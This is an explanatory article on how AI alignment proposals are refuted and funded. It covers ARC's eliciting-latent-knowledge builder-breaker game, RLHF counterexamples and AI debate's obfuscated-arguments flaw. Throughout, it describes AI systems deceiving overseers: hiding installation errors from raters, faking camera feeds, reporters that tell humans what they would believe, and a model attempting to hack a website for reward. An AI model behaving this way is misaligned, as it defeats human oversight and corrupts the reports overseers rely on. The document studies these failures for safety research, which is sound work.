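# Counterexamples to AI alignment proposals as research that funders pay for

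## What it means to break an alignment proposal

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems do what their designers intend. *The Alignment Project*, the UK AI Security Institute's fund for such work, describes the goal as powerful systems that "reliably act as we intend them to", without unintended or harmful behaviour. Researchers pursue that goal partly by writing alignment proposals, each of which describes a method for aligning an AI system and makes a claim about when the method works. Breaking a proposal means showing that this claim is false.

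Much of this work happens before anyone has built the system in question. Many proposals concern AI more capable than any that exists, and some researchers fear that a method could fail soon after systems pass human ability, too late for anyone to develop a replacement. Such a proposal is therefore often a few pages of prose describing what data to collect, what to train on it, what to reward, and why the result should be safe. A critic has to work from this description because there are no test scores to dispute.

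### A proposal on paper

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), uses a simple hypothetical case of a building that guards a diamond. The building has a camera and too many moving parts for a person to operate well, so the owner hands control to an AI. One part of the AI predicts what the camera will show after any given sequence of actions. People rate some of these predicted videos, and a second model learns to imitate their ratings. The AI then searches through many sequences of actions and carries out one whose predicted video the second model rates highly.

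The method is appealing because nobody has to understand the plans. People can't make sense of a sequence of several hundred actuator movements, but anyone can watch a video and see whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. The claim is that a system that picks plans by this standard will keep the diamond safe.

The human ratings measure how good the predicted video looks, not whether the diamond is safe. Some plans swap the diamond for a convincing fake or feed the camera a false picture, and their predicted videos look as good as those of plans that really protect the diamond. The search therefore does not favor either kind of plan, and training on these ratings has produced a system that makes the video look good.

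If the AI correctly predicts that the camera will still show a diamond after a thief has tampered with it, the AI's internal calculations must account for the tampering somewhere, but the rater never sees that information. The report takes its title from the resulting problem, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which is to train a model to report the information it has rather than what a human evaluator would believe.

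### Four ways to refute it

The account of the faked video is a failure story, a step-by-step description of how a proposal could plausibly lead to a badly misaligned system, usually without any formal mathematics. One person who understands the proposal can write a failure story without running any experiments. ARC's researchers work largely this way, in a game between a "builder" who proposes methods and a "breaker" who looks for cases that defeat them.

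Checking a failure story is harder, because no procedure settles whether a story is plausible. A sceptic can only ask for more detail (which plan, which camera, why training would produce a system that behaves like this) and look for a contradiction. Christiano and colleagues compare a loosely told story to a proof that a mathematician leaves informal, expecting that someone could write it out in full. They treat a breaker's failure to supply the detail on request as a warning that the breaker is relying on intuition the argument does not yet support.

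A counterexample is a specified case in which a proposal's claim is false. ARC's report also counts informal cases, provided that their authors could make them precise. A formal counterexample is already precise, and a reader can calculate the failure. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives one for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a widely used training method. In RLHF, people judge an AI's outputs, a learning system infers from the judgements what people value, and further training pushes the AI towards outputs that score well.

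In their example, an AI agent installs a graphics driver and then tries to install a second package, CUDA, which may fail. The human rater sees only a log file. The agent can add a short command that suppresses error messages, so that if the installation fails, the log looks exactly as it would if the agent had stopped after the driver. To the rater, stopping after the driver is worth 0, a visible failure is worth −5, and a hidden failure is worth −5 − *r*, where *r* is how much the rater minds the concealment. If a rater who sees such a log assigns probability *p* to a hidden failure, the rater values the log at −*p*(5 + *r*) on average, compared with −5 for a log that shows an error. The agent is therefore rated higher for hiding the error whenever *p* is less than 5/(5 + *r*).

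So if the rater minds concealment as much as failure (*r* = 5), the threshold is one half, and a rater who thinks concealment less likely than not will train the agent to conceal. A rater who does not mind concealment at all will do so unless certain that the agent is concealing. The algebra takes a few minutes to check. When Lang and colleagues ran the training in simulation, the agent's behaviour switched at the threshold given by the formula. The effort goes into building the model, which requires defining every state, action and observation, as well as the rater's beliefs. A critic can still dispute whether anything real resembles the model. Lang and colleagues call their examples intentionally simple and expect the same effect in much larger systems, with logs thousands of lines long.

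That counterexample applies to one training method. The same paper also contains something close to an impossibility result, which is a proof that no method can satisfy a stated set of conditions together. Even if the designers know exactly what the rater sees and believes, and can collect unlimited comparisons, in some environments no learning algorithm can work out what the rater values. For example, a successful installation of CUDA leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the ratings determine only an average of the values of those two outcomes. A set of values that assigns an extremely high value to success with the errors suppressed can therefore fit every rating as well as the true one.

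In the general version, *G* lists the true value of every possible course of events, and the matrix **B** converts those values into what the rater expects, given what the rater can see. Adding to *G* any list that **B** turns into zeros leaves the ratings unchanged. If a nonzero list of this kind can arise from some reward function in that environment, no algorithm can recover *G* from ratings alone without further assumptions.

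Impossibility results are usually the hardest of the four to produce, because the author has to define a whole class of methods and reason about all of them at once. Experts can check the proof line by line, and disputes tend to be about its conditions. In a second example from Lang and colleagues, where the agent installs Python and the NumPy package, the troublesome lists do not exist and the ratings do determine what the rater values. Their result is also stated "without further assumptions", so adding assumptions might avoid it. They suggest letting the rater question the system about what happened off the log, which raises the ELK problem again.

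The last way to refute a proposal is to run the method and watch it fail. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained two small language models, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs. They then asked people to judge outputs from before and after training, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. Human approval rose by between 6 and 14 percentage points, depending on the set-up, but correctness barely changed. On one version of the question task, people accepted 41 per cent of the wrong answers before training and 65 per cent afterwards. The share of incorrect programs they accepted rose by 18 percentage points.

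They also refuted the claim that a method's success at detecting deliberately planted misbehaviour is a good guide to its success on unplanned errors. A method that had detected planted misbehaviour almost perfectly in earlier work did no better than chance on these unplanned errors.

The study took 150 hours of work from 45 evaluators, in addition to the model training. The code is public, so another team could repeat the study with similar effort. The failure did happen, but we don't know how far it extends. The models were from 2023 and had about seven billion parameters, which makes them far weaker than current systems. The raters worked under time pressure, and the reward for programs was a proxy based on passing the two simplest tests. A defender of RLHF could fairly reply that better-equipped raters would do better, but that is a new proposal that needs its own test.

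All four are negative results, a broader term for any finding that a method, claim or line of work fails. The term also covers less dramatic outcomes, such as a failed attempt to express an idea mathematically, where the researcher can say why it failed.

### What a single case can refute

How much a counterexample damages a proposal depends on what the proposal claimed. Some proposals claim to work whatever the AI turns out to be like inside, and a single case of failure, however unlikely, refutes that claim. ARC deliberately sets itself this standard because it wants methods that keep working however far developers scale up their models. Its report assumes, for instance, that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables joined by probabilities. ARC concedes that a real system would be far messier. But the assumption is neither contradictory nor physically impossible, so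 the training method must work for such a predictor, "regardless of how likely that is".

Most engineering claims are weaker than that. Someone who installs many cameras, each watching the others, is claiming that the system will *probably* be safe. The story of the faked video can lower that probability without refuting the claim. How much it does so depends on how likely the case is and whether anyone had already allowed for it. Suppose a company gives its method a 90 per cent chance of working, and a critic then describes a situation in which it is certain to fail. If the company had assumed its usual 90 per cent in that situation too, the estimate drops to about 89 per cent when the situation has a 1 per cent chance of arising, and to 45 per cent when it has a 50 per cent chance. If the company had already counted the situation among the ways to fail, the estimate should not change.

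If a critic found a counterexample to a proposal quickly, that suggests its proposers had not looked very hard and that there are other failures to find. The estimate may therefore need to fall further than the arithmetic for that one case implies. An experiment is more useful here than a story, since it measures how often the method fails under known conditions.

Christiano and colleagues think it is sensible to install extra sensors, but they don't rely on them because a sufficiently capable AI may get around them, and because they would rather not live with an AI that is looking for ways to do so. A reader who only wants to protect a diamond next year could accept their whole account of how the sensors could fail and still buy them.

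Claims can also be conditional, and then the critic has to say which part is false. Before Lang and colleagues wrote, other researchers had proved that human comparisons determine the best behaviour for an AI if the human sees everything that happens and chooses according to a particular statistical model. That theorem is still valid, but the CUDA example shows what goes wrong when the human sees less, as is usual in practice, so it refutes anyone who relied on the theorem outside its conditions.

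### Who pays for it

Somebody has to pay for this work, in money or in reputation, and four kinds of payer matter here.

In a prize contest, funders pay for individual entries. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran one for solutions to ELK, and its announcement, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, reviewed the known counterexamples. The judges later acknowledged in *ELK prize results* that they had made "many fuzzy judgment calls".

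Philanthropic grantmakers pay for people and projects, generally in advance. The largest in this report is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It says it has supported AI safety since 2015 and has helped its founding donors give away over $4 billion across all causes (Coefficient Giving, 2025). The Long-Term Future Fund was much smaller. Its parent organisation, EA Funds, counts more than 820 mostly small grants since 2017, totalling just under $35 million. The fund's managers announced its closure in 2026 in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. A successor, the Transformative AI Fund, covers many of the same areas.

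Governments fund research on a larger scale, often jointly with others. The UK AI Security Institute and its partners in the Alignment Project awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in the first round. The programme is now closed to applications.

Journals reward counterexamples with academic credit. The Alignment Journal, which began inviting submissions in 2026, lists impossibility theorems, counterexamples and refutations of published results among the work it seeks, and says "we would like more of them".

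Every funder faces the same difficulty, which is that a failure story takes little effort to write and a good deal to evaluate, and its writer has usually built nothing that anyone can use. How do funders credit a researcher who breaks a proposal? How can they tell an important refutation from a correct but minor objection? And do they pay too little for breaking proposals, compared with what they pay for building them?

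## The builder-breaker method, step by step

ARC's builder-breaker game follows a method that Paul Christiano described in 2021, before the ELK report came out. Christiano ran OpenAI's language model alignment team before he founded ARC. He wanted to rule out what he called egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Most techniques for avoiding it depend on facts nobody yet knows, such as what neural networks learn and how this changes as the networks grow. Christiano was looking for an algorithm that would work however those facts turned out.

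He therefore applied the worst-case standard that ARC would later use for ELK, under which any plausible failure defeats a proposal. The breaker can win by telling a plausible story in which the algorithm produces an egregiously misaligned system, or by showing that the algorithm is uncompetitive because it costs much more or performs much worse than the ordinary training method it would replace. If proposals didn't have to be competitive, a builder could win by proposing an AI that does nothing. Competitiveness also matters in practice. Christiano and colleagues expect that if incomprehensible but effective systems are the cheapest kind to build, somebody will have a strong incentive to build them.

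Christiano takes a broad class of algorithms and tries to tell one story in which they all fail. If he can't, he specifies the algorithm more precisely, which usually makes a failure easier to find. Once he has a story, he adds detail until it is either coherent or contradicts itself or something known about the world. If the story is coherent, he repairs the algorithm or looks for a new one that can handle the difficulty. When he runs out of new algorithms, he goes back to the old stories and examines them more closely. Sometimes he then adds an explicit assumption about the world and discards every story that violates it.

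This bar is much higher than in practical engineering, but it may make the research faster. Thinking of one way an algorithm could fail often takes less time than working out how it behaves in practice. Researchers can also work with simple, extreme cases, because the algorithm has to succeed in those too.

### Three proposals and the stories against them

Christiano's first example was the human-feedback method from the vault. To check whether the story of the faked video stayed plausible in more detail, he imagined an AI that designs a computing cluster. The AI writes configuration files with security holes that no person would recognise, and sends a harmless-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. The attacker corrupts the benchmarks people use to judge the cluster, so the design scores well. Christiano thought something like this was pretty likely eventually, though far from certain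 and perhaps a long way off. Nothing in the story contradicted what he knew about the world, and that was enough for him to reject human feedback as a worst-case solution.

One repair is to give the raters AI assistants that point out consequences of a plan that a person would miss, as in iterated amplification and related schemes. To keep the assistants trustworthy, the designers train them only on tasks that people can keep splitting until the parts are small enough for a person to check directly.

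In Christiano's story against this family of schemes, an AI learns its model of the world through gradient descent, the standard training procedure, which adjusts a network's parameters in small steps to reduce its errors. With enough video, gradient descent could find a model of physics that predicts both what the camera will show and what happens out of view, such as which code a computer is running. Those predictions are worth money and have no close substitute. But the search that found the model was far larger than any the assistants can carry out, and nobody can divide it into pieces for them. Designers who refuse to use the model are uncompetitive. If they use it, the AI may choose a plan in which computers out of view hack the cameras, and the assistants can't tell.

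Imitative generalisation was the next repair. The designers search only among models that a person could understand, perhaps with help, rather than accepting whichever model predicts the video best. They look for one that seems plausible to the person and lets the person predict the next frame. They hope that somebody who understands the model well enough to predict the video can also tell whether a camera has stopped showing the truth.

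Christiano told a more exotic story, in which the best model describes the world atom by atom and the video can be read directly from the bits in a simulated computer. A person using this model could predict every pixel. But the search would leave out facts about which atoms make up a diamond or a human being, because they would make the model more complicated without improving its predictions. The person therefore wouldn't know whether the diamond is there.

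When Christiano added detail, this story stopped being plausible, because the simulation would have to include the computer that runs it, and no computer can simulate itself in that much detail. He then revised the story. A real AI would have to reason about some things in a rough, high-level way, but its model could still be lower-level than the human one, or simply alien, which would cause the same difficulty. He concluded that this version probably could happen, and went back to improving or replacing imitative generalisation.

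Asking for detail caught a real error here. But the same person wrote the story, found the flaw and judged the new version sound, so a reader who doubts it has only that person's word to go on.

### What counts as winning

Christiano counts two outcomes as success. The first is a precise algorithm for which nobody can tell a plausible failure story, so it is ready for people to build and test. The second is a single account of why alignment might be impossible, which he builds by combining many failures. Such an account would show which extra assumptions about the world any working method must make.

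In 2021 he estimated a 25–50 per cent chance of finding a strategy that looks as if it works. He thought a failed search would probably still identify some hard cases, meaning simple situations in which egregious misalignment seems inevitable. A funder who accepts this reasoning should value a breaker's work even when no repair follows. But the work has to do more than collect separate failures, because one story that explains why twenty algorithms fail is worth much more than a separate story for each.

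### The predictor and the reporter

The ELK report applies the method to a single problem. In the vault example, the predictor is the part of the AI that forecasts what the camera will show. The builder adds a reporter, a second output that uses the same internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the reporter is honest, people can reject any plan for which it answers "no", even if they don't understand how the theft would work.

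To attack a way of training the reporter, the breaker has to say how the predictor works inside, because the reporter reads the predictor's calculations. Christiano and colleagues assume for this purpose that the predictor uses a Bayes net. Each node stands for a fact, from the voltage on a wire to whether the diamond is in the room, and arrows show which facts depend on which. The predictor fixes the nodes for the planned actions and the video so far, then calculates the probabilities of all the other nodes' values. Any tampering it foresees must appear somewhere in these probabilities, which leaves little room to argue about whether the predictor "really knows".

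The people who label the training data have a Bayes net too, with different nodes. The predictor might have a node for every position in space, recording what is there, while the human net has one node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". An honest reporter converts the predictor's values into the human net's, in this case by finding the diamond among the positions and setting the human node to match. Christiano and colleagues call this reporter the direct translator.

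The reporter they fear is the human simulator. It uses only the actions and the predicted video to predict what a person who saw them would conclude, and gives that as its answer. The direct translator instead tells people what they should believe, given what the predictor has inferred. When a fake diamond looks perfect on camera, the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe, so the AI again has a reason to fake it.

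### Two rounds in the vault

The builder first proposes training the reporter on easy questions and hoping that it stays honest on hard ones. A weak AI operates the vault, and its attempts to tamper are so clumsy that people can always tell what happened and label each case correctly. The reporter learns from these labels.

The breaker replies with the Bayes net case. The builder explains that training should produce the direct translator, and the breaker points out that the human simulator would give the same answers, because what people believe is true in every training example. The two reporters therefore have the same loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. If people mislabel even one example, the human simulator does better, because it copies the mistake. The builder may still argue that the case is implausible, or ask for more detail and look for an inconsistency.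 But the breaker can win the round without proving that training *will* produce the human simulator, because nobody has an argument that it won't.

The breaker does have to show that the failure is clear. The model must understand the question, its answer must be plainly wrong, and it must have the information to answer correctly. Borderline cases don't count. If a thief replaces the diamond's atoms with new carbon atoms over many years, people could argue about whether the diamond is still there, so the breaker uses a thief who quickly swaps it for a fake.

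In the second round, the builder has the labels come from a trusted person who operates the vault and tries to fool another person who is watching. Suppose a human could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and uses number 9. The observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, checks them, and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer now gets the answer wrong in training, while the direct translator gets it right, so the first counterexample no longer works.

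The breaker's new reporter still reasons with human concepts, but better than any observer does. It checks all hundred weaknesses, finds that the plan uses number 9, and reports the tampering. During training it errs only when the predictor itself has missed what the operator did, and the direct translator errs in those cases too. The training data therefore still don't favor the direct translator over the new reporter. Later, a much stronger AI finds an attack that isn't among the hundred. Under conditions that look harmless, a physical effect unknown to humans makes the transistors corrupt the computer's memory. The direct translator would report this attack, but the new reporter has no concept for it and answers that the diamond is safe.

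The breaker has won again, but the repair forced a more demanding counterexample. The first needed only a plan that a human observer would misread, while the second needs an AI that uses knowledge no human has. Under the worst-case standard, both rounds still count as losses for the builder.

The builder's next idea is to have AI assistants teach people what the predictor knows. Christiano and colleagues answer that gradient descent may acquire some knowledge with much less compute than anything resembling science would need. They compare a future version of AlphaFold, an AI that predicts protein shapes, with a system that could explain *why* a protein folds as it does. The second might take far more compute to train, which would make the method uncompetitive. Imitative generalisation might avoid this problem, but the best model it finds may have no nodes for "diamond" or "robber", which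 would leave people unable to label anything except the video.

### Assuming that the model learns what the loss rewards

In all these rounds, the breaker uses "get what you train for", a tactic that *Prizes for ELK proposals* recommends to breakers as very general. If the builder proposes to train a model with some loss, the breaker supposes that the model chooses its outputs to minimize that loss, and asks what such a model would do. For example, if the loss measures agreement with human labels, the model predicts human labels. The builder can reply that realistic training would not produce such a model, or that the method is safe even if it does.

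The tactic explains why ARC doubted that better data alone could solve ELK. The breaker can describe a reporter that predicts the labelling process instead of reporting the truth, however good the labels are. ARC therefore looked for ways to penalise the dishonest reporter for how it works inside, even when it gives the same answers as the honest one.

A penalty on complexity can favour the direct translator while the predictor's net is small, because the human simulator has to contain an entire model of how a person thinks, and the translator only has to locate each human concept in the predictor. The human model has a fixed size, but the translation can grow with the net, for instance from solid objects to molecules, then to atoms, then to fields. At some point the translator becomes more complicated than the human simulator, and the penalty favours the simulator.

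A penalty on computing time did better. The direct translator can reuse calculations that the predictor has already done, whereas the human simulator must also work out what a person would conclude. Christiano and colleagues argue that this extra work may be easy enough on the questions people actually ask that training would still favor the human simulator. They could not rule out a clever set of questions that would make it hard, and they left the idea open for further research. The breaker may therefore lack a decisive counterexample even to a proposal that ARC doesn't accept.

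Christiano used the same approach on proposals from outside the Alignment Research Center (ARC). According to ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, these rested on two hopes. One was that if an AI tampers with one sensor, people could reveal it by deploying other sensors or running experiments. The other was that covert tampering would resemble tampering that people can see. A breaker can counter the first hope by supposing that the AI has cut the camera and the controls off from the world and replaced them with a convincing simulation, so that no later action reveals anything. The breaker can counter the second by supposing that the undetectable plans have nothing in common with the detectable ones that a human could recognise. ARC added both suppositions to its list of features that a new proposal had to handle, so each round made the next one harder for builders.

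### Objections to the worst-case standard

Many people find the learned models in these stories unrealistic. No neural network will simulate physics atom by atom or reason with a tidy Bayes net, and people don't reason with Bayes nets either. Christiano replies that powerful models will probably still do some things that resemble logical deduction or updating on evidence, among many other things. If a method fails on simple reasoning, he sees little reason to expect it to work on complicated reasoning, and he hasn't seen an alignment scheme that needs complexity to work. A bigger, messier network is more likely to have a desirable property in *some* part, such as a neuron that people can interpret, but less likely to have it in *every* part.

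This is a good reply to someone who thinks that messiness will save a method, but it's less useful for predicting when the method will fail. The ELK report concedes that messiness may change the timing. In a deliberately simplified example, a method that works until a tidy predictor has a billion parameters might work until a messy one has a trillion. A company deciding whether to release a model would care a great deal about that difference.

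Other critics say the task is impossible because any algorithm must be egregiously misaligned under *some* conditions. Christiano agrees that feasibility is one of his biggest worries. His optimism comes from what he calls a soup of intuitions. He observes that researchers in mathematics and theoretical computer science surprisingly often either solve a problem or come to understand why they can't, and worst-case alignment seems to him more like those problems than a messy practical one. His own thinking had also advanced a good deal over ten years. None of this is strong evidence, and he says it would be crazy to be confident because of it, but it does support the more modest claim that trying and failing could still be informative.

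Theorists, who are used to precise worst cases, have a related complaint. If an algorithm runs slowly on some graph, anyone can write out the graph and check, but nobody can write out a whole world, so there is no exact test for whether one is "plausible". Christiano sees this as mostly a difference of degree. Theorists rarely write out the full graph either, and early cryptographers told informal stories about how someone might learn a secret before they settled on formal definitions of security. Cryptographers did eventually get those definitions, though, while in 2021 ARC had no formal definition even of what it means for a model to "know" something.

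Finally, many machine learning researchers distrust theory that has no experiments to correct it. Christiano conceded much of this. He thought there was perhaps a 50 per cent chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only empirical work would matter. He expected that even after a theoretical success, practical work would need orders of magnitude more investment. He still argued for starting on paper, because a researcher can reject many strategies there in the time it takes to implement one, and can study failures that current models are too weak to exhibit.

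The point about weak models applies much less now. Christiano wrote *Returning to ARC* in 2026, when he came back as its executive director. In it, he describes a model that tries to hack into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, to get reward. He sees no conceptually surprising step between that and an AI that would try to take over a government. He also says he used to underrate scientific understanding. He now thinks it should make up the large majority of alignment work, with a smaller effort on fundamentally new methods.

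### What became of the method at ARC

The ELK report was optimistic about significant progress by the end of 2022, either in solving the problem or in understanding why it is so difficult. Christiano gave perhaps a 50 per cent chance that a worst-case solution was possible at all. A prize contest brought in many proposals, but the Alignment Research Center (ARC) found that most explored approaches it had also considered. ARC then turned to explaining how neural networks produce their behaviour, and in 2025 it chose a more specific goal.

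The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes that goal as estimating a network's average output better than random sampling can. Suppose a detector outputs 1 if an AI's action would be catastrophic and 0 if it wouldn't. Developers could train the AI to keep the detector's average output low, but if catastrophes are rare, they would have to run the AI an enormous number of times before seeing one. If the detector outputs 1 only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a one-in-a-million chance, the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would need roughly 10¹⁸ runs to estimate this, while someone who knows the detector's structure can estimate each condition's probability separately, with about three million runs in total.

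ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it follows from the network's structure, without assuming that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. For example, a network takes *n* binary digits as input, and a rough analysis of its structure suggests an average output of 0. Someone tries a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampler would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator with no explanation for the 1s would answer 100/2ⁿ, because the tests covered only a hundred of the 2ⁿ inputs. This refusal to extrapolate is useful, even if it looks perverse here, because the human simulator answers every training question correctly and still fails on the questions that matter.

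The conjecture behind this work is the matching sampling principle. If a sampler runs a network *N* times, its expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by *N*. The principle holds that a mechanistic estimator can do at least as well in about the same time, if it receives a suitable explanation not much longer than the network. ARC's first version was obviously flawed because the "explanation" could simply state the answer. ARC then gave the network a second input, a randomly chosen context, and required the estimator to do well on average over all contexts. This was another round of the builder-breaker method, but the claim was written mostly in mathematics, and the counterexample didn't depend on anyone finding it plausible. The word "mechanistic" still has no formal definition.

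A more serious threat came from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, which would let someone scramble a program so that no observer with realistic computing power could learn anything from the finished code except what it outputs for each input. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 account by one Alignment Research Center researcher who doesn't claim to speak for the whole organisation, gives this possibility as the reason for a large part of ARC's plan. If a network's weights could hide its workings this way, in the worst case nobody could explain the network by studying it after training. ARC's answer is to watch training and record each new piece of structure as gradient descent adds it.

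If that worked, it would also deal with the attack on the transistors. Whenever the network learned a fact of physics that humans don't know, the explanation would include it too, and the estimate of catastrophe would take it into account. The researcher admits that this part of the agenda is half-baked. ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example, and he says continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

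The repair may also require much more computation. Under the 2025 plan, finding the explanation may take as long as training the network, which would double the total computation. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) considers this a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe, and perhaps it is. But in 2021, ARC wanted solutions that used only slightly more computation than ordinary training, so a strict breaker then could have rejected the plan as uncompetitive.

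The original question about the diamond has become less prominent. The closest current idea at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) is mechanistic anomaly detection, which would check whether an output looks good for the right reasons, and so might distinguish a safe diamond from a hacked camera. An ARC researcher says nobody has turned this idea into a well-defined conjecture, and lists it as optional and "mostly on the back burner". One of ARC's best results is an algorithm that beats sampling on multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of neural network, when averaged over randomly chosen weights. With the contest platform AIcrowd, ARC has launched a public challenge to improve on ARC's algorithms for these networks. This work is still far from handling large trained models, but anyone can run the code and check which estimate is closer.

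In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives the organisation about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. This isn't directly comparable with his 2021 estimates, which had no such deadline. He is fairly confident that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. He still thinks the approach is worth trying, because he sees a 20–30 per cent chance that existing methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. If ARC's approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

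## How a flaw in AI debate was found, repaired and contested

ARC's builders and breakers worked mostly on paper and inside one organisation, while AI debate has a longer public history. People found a flaw in the proposal by trying it out, and researchers have been repairing it since.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train AI systems whose work is too complicated for a person to check. Two AIs argue about whether an answer is right, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards the AI that won. The debaters should narrow the argument to a point that a person can settle, so the judge doesn't have to understand the whole answer.

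Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of an AI that submits a large software change. A second AI reviews the code and claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first AI traces the function step by step. The reviewer objects to the step that calls a library, and the first AI cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the software uses a different version of the library. The judge then only has to look up a version number.

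Debate of this kind is recursive. One debater splits a claim into subclaims that together support it, the opponent picks one to challenge, and the debaters repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach something the judge can decide. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that a judge with limited time could use such a debate to get correct answers to any problem in PSPACE, a very large class that covers roughly everything a computer could solve with limited memory and unlimited time. But they assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power, so an honest debater could always work out which subclaim was false. Nobody expected real AIs to have that much power, but the hope was that an AI's own way of representing a problem would let it find the false subclaim anyway.

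### What happened when people debated

Barnes and Christiano tested the idea with human debaters in *Debate update* (2020). Researchers and paid contractors argued about physics problems involving icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. One side defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The first judges, hired online, were often inattentive, so the researchers began screening judges. Judges had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly. They also had to get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the debate problems would be too hard for them to solve alone.

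The dishonest side found several ways to cheat, and the researchers changed the rules each time. Some debaters dodged questions, so the researchers introduced a fixed format of claims and objections. Others made ambiguous statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them, so the researchers added cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater saved when the statement was made. The copy doesn't know how the debate has gone since. Because human debaters can't be copied, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate took the copy's place.

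None of these rules dealt with the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both sides knew was wrong, though neither knew where the mistake was. In Barnes and Christiano's recipe, the debater picks a subclaim that sounds relevant, is probably true if the debater's answer is right, and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has accumulated enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

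The recipe can be stated exactly in logic. To defend a false claim *F*, the debater picks a statement *A* that nobody can settle, and asserts both "*A*" and "if *A*, then *F*". Together they imply *F*. Since *F* is false, exactly one of them must be false, but identifying it requires knowing whether *A* is true. The debater can split each assertion again in a similar way, using a new unsettled statement. After ten rounds there are 1,024 subclaims. Exactly one is false, and it could equally well be any of them.

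If an argument has 1,000 subclaims and one is false, a judge who checks one at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the flaw. Otherwise, the judge sees a true subclaim, just as in a sound argument. The judge would have to check 500 subclaims for an even chance of finding the flaw, and 950 for a 95 per cent chance.

Listening to the opponent doesn't help the judge either. An honest opponent can only say that there is a mistake somewhere and that any particular subclaim is very probably fine, but a dishonest opponent can say the same about a sound argument with 1,000 true subclaims. If the judge accepts such arguments, training rewards AIs for obfuscation, but rejecting them punishes honest AIs whose arguments are long.

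Barnes and Christiano also describe a debate about whether a huge number, RSA-2048, has prime factors. A quick test shows that it does without revealing what they are. The dishonest debater claims that there are no prime factors below some number *X* and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to say which, and RSA encryption is secure only if that is infeasible. Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat debate in practice, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that type. They found no similar way to recognise dishonest arguments in the physics debates. Two of the honest arguments in those debates already had 20 to 30 claims with much still to be written out, and judges often had to be at least 99 per cent sure about a single claim to favour the honest side.

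As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying. This shows that the failure is possible, but not how common it would be. They don't report how often judges were fooled, and nobody had systematically tested whether other experts could find the mistakes in the arguments. Irving and others had already pointed out years earlier that the best play might be beyond any real debater. The new finding was that people arguing in ordinary English could often create this situation on purpose.

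This flaw led debate's proponents to narrow their claims for it. They had hoped debate could verify anything supported by an argument that a person could follow step by step, even if the whole argument was too long for anyone to read. Barnes and Christiano now trusted it only for arguments that were short enough to search for a flaw, or robust enough to hold unless many steps were wrong. They thought many important decisions had no such argument. For example, an expert with long experience may be justifiably 90 per cent sure of something but unable to write down steps that a layperson could check.

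### Writing out the whole argument

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published a first repair, doubly-efficient debate, in 2023. It drops recursion and requires a debater to write out the entire argument, down to steps a person could judge. An honest opponent with realistic computing power can then check every step and point to a false one, so the human judge only has to look at that step.

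This removes the obfuscation, because the support for every subclaim is now written down, but it also takes away most of debate's appeal. In the software example, the first AI would have to document every piece of code thoroughly enough to answer any plausible objection in advance. If each claim rests on ten others and the argument is ten levels deep, the debaters must handle ten billion steps at the bottom level, even though the judge reads only one of them. In the ELK report's terms, the repair makes debate uncompetitive for large problems.

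### Putting odds on the mistake

The second repair, prover-estimator debate, brings recursion back and changes the opponent's job. The prover splits a claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives a probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim for the next round and says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right. In the last round, the human judge decides whether the remaining subclaim is true. The prover gains if the estimator was wrong in the direction the prover named, and loses if it was wrong in the other direction.

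Suppose the prover presents the false argument with 1,000 subclaims in three rounds, splitting each claim into ten, and neither AI knows where the mistake is. The estimator gives each of the first ten claims a 10 per cent chance of being false, and each subclaim in the third round a 0.1 per cent chance. If the prover says this last estimate is too high, it is right 999 times in 1,000 and gains 0.001 each time. The other time, the judge finds the false subclaim and the prover loses 0.999. The prover therefore gains nothing on average, and could do better only if it knew where the mistake was.

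The estimator must also be consistent. It gives each subclaim a probability conditional on the earlier ones, so it can express the belief that exactly one of ten is false by giving the tenth a probability of zero if the first nine are true. In each round, the prover can earn a reward by correctly predicting how these estimates will disagree with the estimator's earlier estimate for the claim the subclaims support. The rewards grow each round. An honest prover may lose points early, while the estimator is lying, but when the estimator must either give honest estimates or have the judge check them, the prover can win back more than it lost.

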